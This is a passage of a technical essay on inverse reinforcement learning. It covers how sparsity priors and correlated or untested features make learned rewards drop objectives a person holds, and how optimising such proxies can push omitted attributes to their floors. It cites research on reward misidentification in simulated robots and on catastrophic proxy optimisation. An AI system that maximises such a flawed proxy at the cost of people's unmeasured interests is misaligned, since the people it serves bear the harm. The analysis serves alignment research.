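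Syed and Schapire assume that the sign of every weight is known, for instance that collisions are bad. An engineer who doesn't know the signs can list each feature twice, once negated, which raises the figure for 1,000 features only to about 203 million. But knowing the signs saves data without assuming that any weight is zero. In a driving simulator, the demonstrator deliberately hit cars 2.23 times a second and left the road 8 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced both habits. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions and stayed on the road, and it did the same with no demonstrations.

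In both bounds, k counts every feature on the list, including those with zero weight, so someone with ten objectives on a list of 1,000 features has k = 1,000. Abbeel and Ng showed that shortening the list helps, using a grid where each of the 64 regions had a 90% chance of carrying no reward. A learner that was told which regions had rewards needed fewer demonstrations than one that had to consider all 64. A sparsity prior gives a learner less information, because it assumes that few features matter without identifying them.

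A commenter on the post argues that even if a language model represents goodness along a single direction, that direction means something only to a model that already has the concept, just as one number could not explain an elephant to an alien who had never heard of elephants. The bounds assume that the learner can already measure every feature, so they leave out the data and computation needed to learn what fairness or dignity is.

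Finally, these guarantees are about performance. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function. It only has to reproduce the expert's feature totals in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Recovering every reward that fits the behaviour can be much harder, even when the reward has few dimensions. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) constructs problems where the reward has a single unknown weight between −1 and 1, the expert always acts the same way in a given state, and the learner may ask what the expert would do in any state. Learning the whole set of compatible rewards still takes at least as many questions as there are states. So in the worst case, a learner can perform well without a low-dimensional reward, but having one is not enough to find all the rewards that fit.

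### A guarantee for sparse rewards

Komanduru and Honorio prove a guarantee for their own rule, which minimises the L1 norm and requires every margin to be at least 1. The learner knows the person's policy and uses its m samples to estimate the transition probabilities. For N states and A actions, it is enough that

m ≥ 64/(αβ²) × [((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² × ln(4NA/δ)

Here d is the largest number of states that can follow any one action, so d/N measures how unpredictable the world is. β and α come from two assumptions. The first is that, under some reward whose absolute values add up to 1, the person's action beats every alternative in every state by at least β. The second is that every state can be reached from the starting state in a single step with probability at least α. In the three-room corridor, β is 2/3, but the second assumption fails because no room is one step away from all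 three. Few realistic environments would satisfy this assumption.

For fixed α and γ, the number of samples grows as (d²/β²) log(NA). An earlier version of the paper had N² in place of d², so the improvement is large when each action has only a few possible outcomes.

The proof relies on a small L1 norm, the sum of the absolute rewards, to limit the effect of estimation errors. Let η be the largest error in the coefficients that turn rewards into margins. The error in any margin is then at most η times the L1 norm. The chosen reward has an L1 norm of at most 1/(β − η), and its estimated margins are at least 1. Its true margins are therefore at least 1 − η/(β − η), which is nonnegative as long as η is at most β/2.

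This guarantees only that the observed policy is optimal under the recovered reward, possibly tied with other policies, not that the recovered reward is the person's own. The all-zero reward, which the method excludes, would pass the same test without any data.

Komanduru and Honorio tested the method on random worlds with five and seven states and γ at only 0.1. They put β at about 0.0032, which gives a rate of about 19 million samples for seven states and seven actions, leaving out the constants. Near the theoretical number of samples, the method succeeded in almost every trial. The rival methods, which included Ng and Russell's linear programme and Bayesian IRL with a Laplace prior, succeeded far less often. Since these two also favour sparse rewards, sparsity alone cannot explain the difference. The more likely cause is the required margin of 1, which leaves room for errors in the estimated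 transition probabilities.

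## How a sparse prior drops objectives a person holds

A penalty that removes chance correlations will also remove a real objective that looks weak in the data. A feature the person cares about can get a weight of zero because its true weight is small, because another feature rises and falls with it, or because the person never made a choice that involved it.

### Small weights

Suppose that, without a penalty, the best-fitting weight for some feature is ŵ. Near that value the fit worsens roughly with the square of the distance from ŵ, so with an L1 penalty the algorithm has to minimise

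½(w − ŵ)² + λ|w|

For positive w, the slope of this expression is w − ŵ + λ, which is zero at w = ŵ − λ. That answer is positive only if ŵ is greater than λ. For negative w, the same steps give w = ŵ + λ, which is negative only if ŵ is below −λ. When ŵ lies between −λ and λ, the expression rises in both directions from zero, so the minimum is at zero. One formula covers every case:

w = sign(ŵ) × max(|ŵ| − λ, 0)

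Statisticians call this soft-thresholding. Each weight moves towards zero by λ, and a weight that would cross zero stops at zero. With several features, the formula applies to each one separately if the features vary independently in the demonstrations.

Take a driver with four objectives, and assume for now that the unpenalised fit finds her true weights exactly:

| Objective | True weight | L1 penalty, λ = 0.2 | L2 penalty, λ = 0.2 |
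|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Comfort | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Distance from cyclists | 0.15 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Quiet at night | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |

A new route saves one unit of time but takes the car eight units closer to cyclists. Its true value to the driver is 1.0 − 8 × 0.15 = −0.2, so she would refuse it. Under the sparse reward its value is 0.8 − 8 × 0 = +0.8, so a car maximising that reward would take it. The L2 penalty divides all four weights by 1.4, so the route scores about −0.14. Every route's score shrinks by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each weight, which can reverse the ranking.

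The size of a weight depends on the unit, so a weight as small as 0.15 may still matter. If the engineer measures the gap in centimetres instead of metres, 0.15 per metre becomes 0.0015 per centimetre, the penalty on it is a hundred times smaller, and the prior no longer removes it. Engineers usually avoid this dependence on units by rescaling each feature so that one unit is its typical variation in the data. But a driver who always leaves cyclists the same wide gap produces very little variation, so one unit might be a few centimetres, and the weight per unit is small however much she cares about the gap. A change of eight units would then be far outside anything in her demonstrations.

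Real estimates are also noisy. Suppose that ŵ has a standard error of 0.1 for every feature. The chance that the L1 penalty returns exactly zero is then:

| True weight | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (irrelevant) | 95% | 68% |
| 0.1 (quiet at night) | 84% | 48% |
| 0.15 (distance from cyclists) | 69% | 30% |
| 0.4 (comfort) | 2% | 0.1% |

Halving λ more than halves the risk to the cyclists. But if the list has 1,000 irrelevant features, it also raises the number of them that get a weight by chance from about 46 to about 317. More data eases this conflict. With a hundred times as many records, the standard error falls to 0.01, and lowering λ to 0.05 would separate the cyclists from the irrelevant features almost perfectly.

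The threshold also applies to each weight separately, so a λ of 0.2 could remove twenty objectives with weights of 0.1, even though together they would count for twice as much as time.

The weights that remain non-zero are also too small, by λ each. *Nonconvex Regularization for Feature Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the effect of this bias in a related problem, estimating the long-run value of 20 states rather than inferring a reward. With many irrelevant features, methods with an L1 penalty were more accurate than one without, but the bias limited their accuracy. A nonconvex penalty, which levels off for large weights, can reduce the bias, but it does not recover the weights below the threshold. In the extreme case, where the penalty is the same for every non-zero weight, the driver's weights could come out as 1.0, 0.4, 0 and 0. The new route would then score +1.0,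 which is further from the truth than before.

### Objectives that move together

Suppose that all the recorded journeys go through streets where cyclists ride alongside parked cars. A driver who keeps well away from the cyclists also keeps well away from the parked cars, so the two distances rise and fall together. If they are exactly equal after rescaling, the fit depends only on the sum of the two weights. Here is what three ways of splitting a total of 0.8 cost:

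| Parked cars | Cyclists | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.80λ | 0.64λ |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.80λ | 0.32λ |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.80λ | 0.50λ |

The L1 penalty is the same for every split with no negative weights. The L2 penalty is lowest for the even one.

With an L1 penalty, the result therefore depends on the fitting program. Breheny, in slides for a University of Iowa course on high-dimensional data, warns that coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time, gives different estimates depending on the order of the features. Suppose the best unpenalised total of the two weights is 1 and λ is 0.2. Both weights start at zero, and the program updates the parked cars' weight first. Soft-thresholding subtracts λ from 1 and sets that weight to 0.8. This leaves 0.2 for the cyclists' weight, which stays at zero because 0.2 does not exceed λ. If the engineer had listed the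 cyclists first, their weight would have been 0.8 and the parked cars' weight would have been zero.

The error does not affect predictions on the same streets, but it appears on a street with cyclists and no parked cars, where a reward that puts all its weight on parked cars does not penalize passing the cyclists closely.

Features that are continuous measurements hardly ever coincide exactly. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) reviews results on the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. If the features come from a continuous probability distribution, the lasso has a single solution with probability one. But that solution can still be arbitrary. Suppose a person puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two standardised features and rates 100 journeys, with random noise of standard deviation 1 in the ratings. With λ at 0.2, the lasso drops one of the two features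 in about 9% of such datasets if the correlation between them is 0.9, about 57% if it is 0.99, and about 86% if it is 0.999. Which of the two objectives it drops is a matter of chance.

The usual remedy is the elastic net, which adds an L2 penalty to the L1 penalty. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, report that it tends to keep or drop strongly correlated features together. In the example with the parked cars, adding an L2 penalty of strength 0.1 gives each feature a weight of 0.36. This even split is a hedge and can also be wrong. If the driver cares only about the cyclists, it understates that concern by more than half and adds a concern for parked cars that the driver doesn't have, though it still leaves the car some reason to keep its distance.

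Features that move in opposite directions cause a different problem. Fast journeys tend to be uncomfortable, so time saved and comfort may have a negative correlation in the demonstrations. For two standardised features with correlation r and positive true weights, and with no noise at all, the L1 penalty removes the weaker one when its weight is at most

λ/(1 + r)

For independent features this is the ordinary threshold λ. When r is −0.5, the threshold doubles. The driver's weight of 0.4 on comfort was well above the earlier threshold of 0.2, but it is now exactly at the threshold and drops to zero. The fitted model accounts for her smooth driving with a lower weight on speed (0.6 instead of 1.0), which incurs a smaller penalty than keeping both weights. People's objectives often conflict, so negative correlation may be a more common reason for losing an objective than near-duplicate features.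 When r and both weights are positive, the threshold falls, and the danger comes from noise instead.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show how well a reward can fit while depending on the wrong features. They trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of simulated robot movements, with a known true reward deciding which of each pair was better. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

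| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, almost every recorded movement approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the spoon and the mouth, although the true reward depends on the distance. The two are equivalent in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps decreasing behind the head, so the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head.

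These networks had no L1 penalty, so this kind of failure can occur without a sparsity prior. In the reaching task, such a prior might have helped. The robot learned to spin its arm because high angular velocity was slightly correlated with success in the data. When Tien and colleagues removed the features that play no part in the true reward, performance improved drastically. The same step did little for the feeding robot, because the true reward uses the feature that misled it.

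### Objectives the demonstrations never test

If every route the driver could have taken was free of cyclists, her choices are equally probable whatever weight she puts on them. The likelihood is flat in that weight, and as long as the prior treats the weights as independent, Bayes' rule leaves

P(w | D) = P(w)

for that feature. The MAP estimate is wherever the prior has its peak. A Laplace prior peaks at zero, and so does the usual Gaussian one, so the L2 penalty deletes an untested objective just as surely as the L1 penalty does. A longer record of the same kind of journey changes nothing.

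Much the same happens in methods that look for an exact fit. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an experimenter who watches a person act in a series of environments. Each environment can rule out some rewards, and the standard rule for choosing among the rest includes a term that favours sparse rewards. That term alone sets the value of any preference that none of the environments has tested.

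Some objectives can go untested no matter how many environments a person acts in. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a rank test on the transition probabilities that shows whether observing two experts is enough to determine a reward up to a constant. They also prove that no number of experts is enough when the state includes an exogenous variable, one that evolves independently of what anyone does, such as sunshine. A reward for sunny days adds the same amount to every policy's value, so it does not affect behaviour.

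Behaviour can contain evidence about things that a person never visibly acts on. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In its main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time without breaking the vase, which the robot can treat as evidence that she wants it intact.

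A simplified calculation shows how strong such evidence can be. Suppose that Alice has a 10% chance of breaking the vase each time she crosses the room if she doesn't care about it, and never breaks it if she does. After 50 crossings, the vase has only about a 0.5% chance of being intact if she doesn't care, so an intact vase favours the hypothesis that she cares by nearly 200 to 1. If the vase stands in a corner where she never walks, it survives either way and the ratio is 1 to 1.

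Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, does this for every feature at once. The input is a single state s₀, the room as the robot finds it. The likelihood of a set of weights is the total probability of all the histories that could have led there:

P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(history ending in s₀ | w)

The maximum causal entropy model of a person gives the probability of each history. The algorithm adds a Gaussian prior and finds the MAP estimate. A version that samples from the posterior was slow and noisy. The robot then maximises a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the reward Alice specified.

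The tests used small grid worlds. In the room with the vase, the algorithm inferred a negative weight on broken vases, and the robot walked around it. In another world, Alice had specified no reward, but a basket that had started empty now held two apples. The algorithm inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, and the robot kept picking them. In a third, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked batteries, because the two preferences are almost indistinguishable in that world. The robot still did what Alice wanted and delivered the other battery to the train.

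The method failed when the vase was far from any reasonable path between Alice's starting point and her goal. The inferred weight on broken vases was close to zero, and the robot walked through the vase on the way to its own goal. Two simpler methods avoided this. One penalises any departure from the state in which the robot found the room, and the other penalises making states unreachable. Because they don't infer objectives, they protect untested ones, but they also didn't pick any apples, or fetch the battery when the instructions left out the train.

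Shah and colleagues could also fix the far-away vase case by giving the algorithm less information. If it is not given Alice's starting position, it has to consider histories in which she began at the purple door, where the shortest path to her goal runs through the vase. An intact vase then counts as evidence again, and the robot avoids it. The behaviour is right, but the algorithm has learned nothing about Alice. She never came near the vase, so the algorithm would have inferred the same preference even if she hated it. This errs on the side of caution, which is probably better for a household robot.

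If the algorithm assumes that Alice has been active for longer than she has, it still infers what the robot should avoid, since a longer period without breakages is stronger evidence that she avoids them. But it underestimates what she wants done, because collecting only two apples in 100 time steps, for example, would suggest that she didn't want them much.

The grid worlds had hand-written features and known transition probabilities. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the need for hand-written features and extends the method to simulated bodies with continuous movement. Listing every possible history is no longer feasible, so the method trains one network to predict the previous action and another to predict the previous state, and uses them to simulate backwards from what the robot sees. It then simulates forwards from the resulting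 starting points under the current reward. A feature gains weight if it appears more often in the backward runs than in the forward runs, and loses weight if it appears less often. In some cases a single state, such as a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, was enough to reproduce the skill that had led to it.

Lindner and colleagues still keep the reward linear in features that a network has learned beforehand from other data. A single state contains too little information to identify the relevant features, and a more flexible model could reward only the observed state. They also warn that the state of the world cannot replace other kinds of supervision. For example, a person's room may be messy because they are too busy to clean it, so the mess doesn't show how clean they want it to be.

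Shah and colleagues describe a further limit, a practical counterpart to Rolland and colleagues' theorem. The algorithm would not infer that people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, because it contains oxygen regardless of what they do. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for household robots but may be important for more capable systems, which might be able to change such things.

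### A zero estimate and a wide posterior

An estimated weight of zero can reflect strong evidence that the true weight is near zero, or no evidence at all. Suppose the driver passed thousands of billboards and never avoided them, though she could have. The posterior for the billboard weight might be centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, which practically rules out a weight of 0.15. If she never met a cyclist, the posterior for the cyclist weight is still the prior. Under a Laplace prior with λ = 1, the probability that its magnitude exceeds 0.15 is 86% (88% under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1). The MAP estimate is zero for both billboards and cyclists, so someone who sees only the estimates can't tell which zero is based on evidence about the driver.

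For small weights, the posterior mean can keep an objective that the MAP estimate drops, but it does not help here, because a symmetric prior also has a mean of zero. Because the reward is linear in the weights, a route's expected reward depends only on their means, so a machine that maximises expected reward ignores the posterior's width. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) compute a complete posterior over weights in their experiments, but the robot plans with the mean. The width matters only if the machine uses it, for example to avoid risky routes or to ask a question first.

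Knowing the direction of a preference changes this. If the engineer is sure that nobody wants to be close to cyclists, the prior can cover only positive weights, with a density proportional to exp(−λw). Without evidence, the MAP estimate is still zero because the density peaks there, but the mean is 1/λ. If λ is 1, a machine that plans with the mean would value a unit of distance from cyclists as much as a unit of the driver's time, so it would not neglect cyclists, though it may be far too cautious.

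The width is only as reliable as the assumptions about what the person could have done. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. But she never compared the prices, so her purchase is not evidence of how much she minds paying more.

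They simulated a similar case on a grid with patches of lava. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of those crossed some lava. The robot assumed that she had also considered avoiding both the goal and the lava, and its beliefs about her reward became badly wrong. In their randomised tests, the robot's posterior tended to be too wide when it assumed she had extra options and too narrow when it overlooked some of her options. The median loss of reward was zero for every type of mistake, but a few runs lost a great deal.

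Omitting a feature from the model is a separate problem, because the feature then has no weight for a prior or posterior to describe. Correlated features absorb some of its effect. Suppose two standardised features have correlation r and true weights a and b. If the model lacks the second, an unpenalised fit gives the first a weight of a + rb. A model without distance from cyclists might therefore overstate how much a driver values keeping away from parked cars.

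The forum post *Data for IRL* describes a small world in which an agent has to fetch a key from one corner before it can open a chest in another. If the features don't record whether the agent has the key, maximum-entropy IRL places some reward along the path to the key but doesn't capture the key's connection to the chest. The post adds that maximum causal entropy IRL works much better in this world but does not solve the general problem.

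In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues found that a reward learned with a fuller set of features led to successful feeding in 97.3% of attempts. When they hid the features that describe the food, this fell to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth while spilling what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of attempts, even though it could not see the food either. The algorithm therefore needed the food features to infer the reward, although the robot could feed well without them. Changing the prior or penalty would not have restored the missing features. Someone has to add them, for instance by demonstrating them to the robot separately.

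### How often true features go missing

To count missed objectives, an experimenter has to know the true ones. They are known in simulations, but recent simulations mostly report other measures. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) sorts simulated experts into types and infers a reward for each type. With two types, it sorted the experts perfectly and gave near-zero weights to irrelevant features, which is a check for false objectives. For the true objectives, it reports a single distance of 1.355 between the inferred and actual weights, which could come from one large weight that disappeared or from several that are slightly off.

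Other papers judge a reward by how well a policy trained on it performs. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does this in three standard control problems, two of which involve balancing or swinging up a pole, and argues that comparing reward functions directly reveals little about whether the task gets done. Judging by performance is reasonable for balancing a pole, but a policy trained on a reward that lacks an objective can still score well if that objective never matters in the test environments.

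*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) compares what a robot learns with the truth, feature by feature. The robot learns from demonstrations of a single feature, such as not moving over a laptop, and its score is the error in its learned version of that feature. The experimenters already know which feature is missing, though, so the score doesn't measure how often a missing feature would go unnoticed.

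No measurement of this kind for human values has turned up. Even for simple arm movements, quantitative evaluations are often missing or use metrics tailored to the method, according to *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Values are also harder to test because nobody has a true list of a person's objectives to check against. An experimenter could partly get around this by paying volunteers according to a formula with, say, ten terms of different sizes, and counting how many of the ten an algorithm recovers from their choices. This would give a miss rate for objectives that people adopt for the experiment, but the rate for those they have held for years could be higher or lower.

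## What a missing objective costs once the reward is optimised

Leaving an objective out of the inferred reward does damage only when the machine sacrifices that objective to score higher on the others, so the damage depends on how much the machine can change. If the reward leaves out cyclists, a program that picks one of three existing routes can be no worse for them than the worst of the three, while a program that designs the road network can be much worse.

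### Objectives that share a resource

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person and a robot. The state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and the person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where the function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ. The person gives the robot a proxy utility that depends on only J < L of the attributes. The robot then moves the world continuously through possible states to maximise the proxy utility.

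Theorem 1 concerns where this ends. If the state settles at a point s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy leaves out.

If an omitted attribute is still above its floor, the robot can lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. This increases the proxy utility, so the robot has not yet maximised it.

Whether the person minds depends on how bad the floor is. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. Take the set of states that are possible and still worth at least u to the person:

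{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

Suppose this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u. Then for any proxy that omits an attribute k, and for any u, however low, there is a number B such that the robot drives utility to u or lower whenever the floor bₖ is below B. If the set is not compact for some u, this guarantee fails. Compactness roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

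The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. The set of possible states worth at least u is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy utility. From that state, the robot can lower attribute k further and use the freed resources to increase proxy utility. The new state has a higher proxy utility than any state worth at least u, so it is worth less than u. The argument holds for any optimisation method, provided the floor on attribute k is low enough to allow this reduction.

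A sufficient condition uses what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The sets are compact if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, every ∂C/∂sᵢ stays above some positive number, and each attribute has diminishing returns, meaning that its sensitivity never increases and tends to zero as the attribute grows.

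The linear rewards common in IRL can fail this condition. Suppose utility and resource use are both linear, and that a unit of resource yields 1 unit of utility when used to save time but only 0.4 when used for comfort. The best plan then puts everything into saving time and lets comfort fall to its floor. A proxy that omits comfort leads to the same plan, so the omission loses no utility. But few people would want that plan, which suggests that a reward linear in such features describes their preferences badly far from their usual circumstances.

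### A bounded loss and an unbounded one

The paper's example is a content recommendation system. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D), so utility is their sum. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the paper models these limits by capping the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only A and B in the proxy.

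Suppose that no attribute can go below 0 and the system starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with high diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 90, so there is a little slack. One path the optimiser could take, treating A and B alike and C and D alike, is:

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 6.00 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 3.74 | 6.00 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
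| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 6.68 | 2.32 | 13.4 | 18.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility first rises to 20, the best possible value, and then falls. When the optimiser has achieved about 90% of the available gain in the proxy, utility is still at least as high as at the start. The last 10% lowers it to 14.1. A designer who checked early would see both utility and the proxy improving.

The loss stops at 3.9 because diversity and well-being stop falling at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present this example as one that meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but a sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is non-negative. Below zero, lowering an attribute further would use resources instead of freeing them, so optimisation does not push it there.

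Changing the two formulas removes the limit. Suppose the four attributes themselves add up to at most 8, and an attribute at level s is worth 1 − e^(−s), which levels off at 1 for large s and falls ever faster below zero. These formulas meet the sufficient condition. Utility starts at 3.46 with each attribute at 2. Optimising a proxy that covers only A and B lowers it to 1.96 if the floor for C and D is 0, to about −293 if the floor is −5, and to about −44,000 if it is −10.

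Real attributes usually have lower limits. A person's health cannot get worse than death, and a forest cannot have fewer than zero trees. The "unbounded" part of the theorem is therefore less worrying than the possibility that the lower limit is already intolerable, as it is for health.

A penalty on weights doesn't account for how far an attribute can fall. If utility is linear in an attribute with a weight of 0.1, and the attribute can fall by 1,000 units, omitting it from the inferred reward can lower utility by 100.

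### Proxies that leave nothing out

A method that never gives an objective zero weight is not necessarily safe. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that ignore some attributes completely, although a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than the person's values. Cross and colleagues find a condition under which a proxy of this second kind can also be catastrophic, meaning that enough optimisation takes the person to the worst available value.

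Their simplest result concerns a world with finitely many states, each worth between 0 and 1. A trained agent passes a safety test if its values differ from the human ones in at most a fraction β of the states. If the human values are not all equal and no state is perfect, a catastrophic set of values can pass whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. If β is smaller, only the exact human values pass. In their example, a railway junction has two switches, which give four possible settings. The agent agrees with the humans about three of them, worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, but gives 1.0 to the setting that makes two trains collide, which the humans value at 0. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and the test would have to rule out an error in every one. The result proves that a catastrophic agent could pass the test, but it does not show that training is likely to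 produce one.

False objectives can do as much harm as missing ones. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either reach a very valuable terminal goal, after which it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state, or stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only on the way. If the proxy reward for the instrumental goal is even a twentieth of the terminal goal's reward, an agent that maximises its average reward stays there for good. An inference method could make a similar mistake by assigning reward to money itself when someone spends a lot of time earning it but values it only for what it buys. A sparsity prior that removes the weight on money would help here, so weakening the prior to protect small objectives risks keeping false ones.

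### How many bits a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use bits of information instead of attributes to measure what is missing. Their agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward r̂. The true reward r* gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1, regardless of how the agent brought it about.

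In this model, performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† somewhere between two baselines. Marklund and colleagues call the higher baseline the contemporary value, V₀, which is the best expected reward from an uninformed policy. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, for example, falls over and stays there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline, the primordial value, is the best expected true reward from maximising an uninformed reward function, which they take to be close to zero and far below V₀. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function does everything it can to bring about an arbitrary state of the world, probably one with no place for people.

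Their main theorem is that an agent can stay at or above the threshold only if

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ q)

- I(r*; r̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the proxy contains about the true reward
- p is the attainability: for each outcome, take the probability that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the largest of these
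- q is the baseline, the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case
- D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)), a divergence that is zero when a equals b and grows as they move apart

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, D is about 2.33 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. If attainability is one in a trillion, the proxy needs at least 290 gigabytes. A yes-or-no comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so reaching even the smaller figure takes more than two million comparisons.

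A simplified case shows why the two factors multiply. The outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable, but nobody knows which when the designer writes the proxy. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group. The designer therefore has to make the top choice good in nearly all the groups, and raising the probability of a good top choice in one group from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 2.33 bits. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan. For a coding agent that maintains software, they guess that specifying one safe outcome could take terabytes and that the plan would need millions or billions of such outcomes.

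The answer depends almost entirely on those inputs, which are guesses. For D to reach one terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. It might be that small, since nearly all possible strings of data are meaningless, but nobody has measured it.

A sparse reward contains very little information by this standard. Suppose that 3 of 100 listed features have non-zero weights, with 8 bits for each weight. There are 161,700 ways to choose the three features, so specifying the choice takes about 17 bits, and the weights take 24, for a total of about 41 bits. That is more than 50,000 times too small for the one-in-a-million case (Marklund and colleagues do not make this comparison). But a reward with weights on all 100 features would have only 800 bits, which is also far too few. The theorem is a problem for every short reward function,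 and removing the sparsity prior barely helps. The 41 bits also leave out any information in the list of features. If an engineer chose the list with human concerns in mind, the choice itself carries information about the true reward.

### If similar outcomes have similar rewards

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. This is false of people, since someone who dislikes a house fire on Tuesday will also dislike one on Wednesday. If a person's true reward were a weighted sum of 100 known features, 800 bits would specify it completely, and the agent could maximise it safely however many outcomes there were.

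Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and offer a partial answer. They divide the outcomes into known cells, so that all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and rewards in different cells remain independent. The same formula then holds with the attainability of cells in place of that of outcomes. They argue that the bound may be just as large as before, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If this is always true within a cell and the environment is deterministic, the cell is exactly as attainable as each outcome in it.

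The bound is much lower if outcomes within a cell are attainable independently of one another. Suppose each cell has 1,000 outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent can reach the cell if it can reach any of its outcomes, so the chance of reaching the cell is about one in a thousand, and the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. With a million outcomes per cell, it drops below 4 bits. Broad concerns such as "nobody gets hurt" cover enormous numbers of outcomes that differ in irrelevant details, and a capable agent can often find one of them even if most are out of reach, so the independent case seems closer to the truth for such concerns. Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to future work, so the theorem does not yet show how many bits human values need.

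It also assumes that the person's values carry no information about which outcomes are attainable. That too is doubtful, since people build roads, hospitals and laws to make the outcomes they want attainable.

### Limited optimisation

The same paper has a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. Let P₀ be an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and let the agent use

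P(π) ∝ P₀(π) × exp(λ × expected proxy reward of π)

In this formula λ is the optimisation pressure, not a penalty strength. At λ = 0 the agent keeps the mixture and earns V₀. As λ grows, it moves towards the policy with the highest proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small K is, some proxy with at most K bits of information about the true reward lets the agent do better than V₀ at some positive λ. The result requires only that the policies in the mixture sometimes differ in true value.

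The proof constructs the proxy by shrinking the true reward and adding independent noise. A little optimisation pressure favours better policies on average, while the noise mostly cancels. A sparse reward's errors all come from the same missing objectives, so they may not cancel. But the proof implies that, for any proxy, when λ first rises above zero, true value changes at a rate equal to the average covariance between proxy value and true value across the policies in the mixture. If that covariance is positive, some optimisation increases true value.

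The theorem does not specify how much optimisation pressure is safe. Engineers limit this pressure by keeping a policy close to an earlier one or by stopping training early, but both methods also limit what the system can achieve. Many AI systems stop learning before deployment and do not explicitly maximise anything afterwards. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a system can behave like the maximiser in their theorem.

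### Nine faulty rewards in simulation

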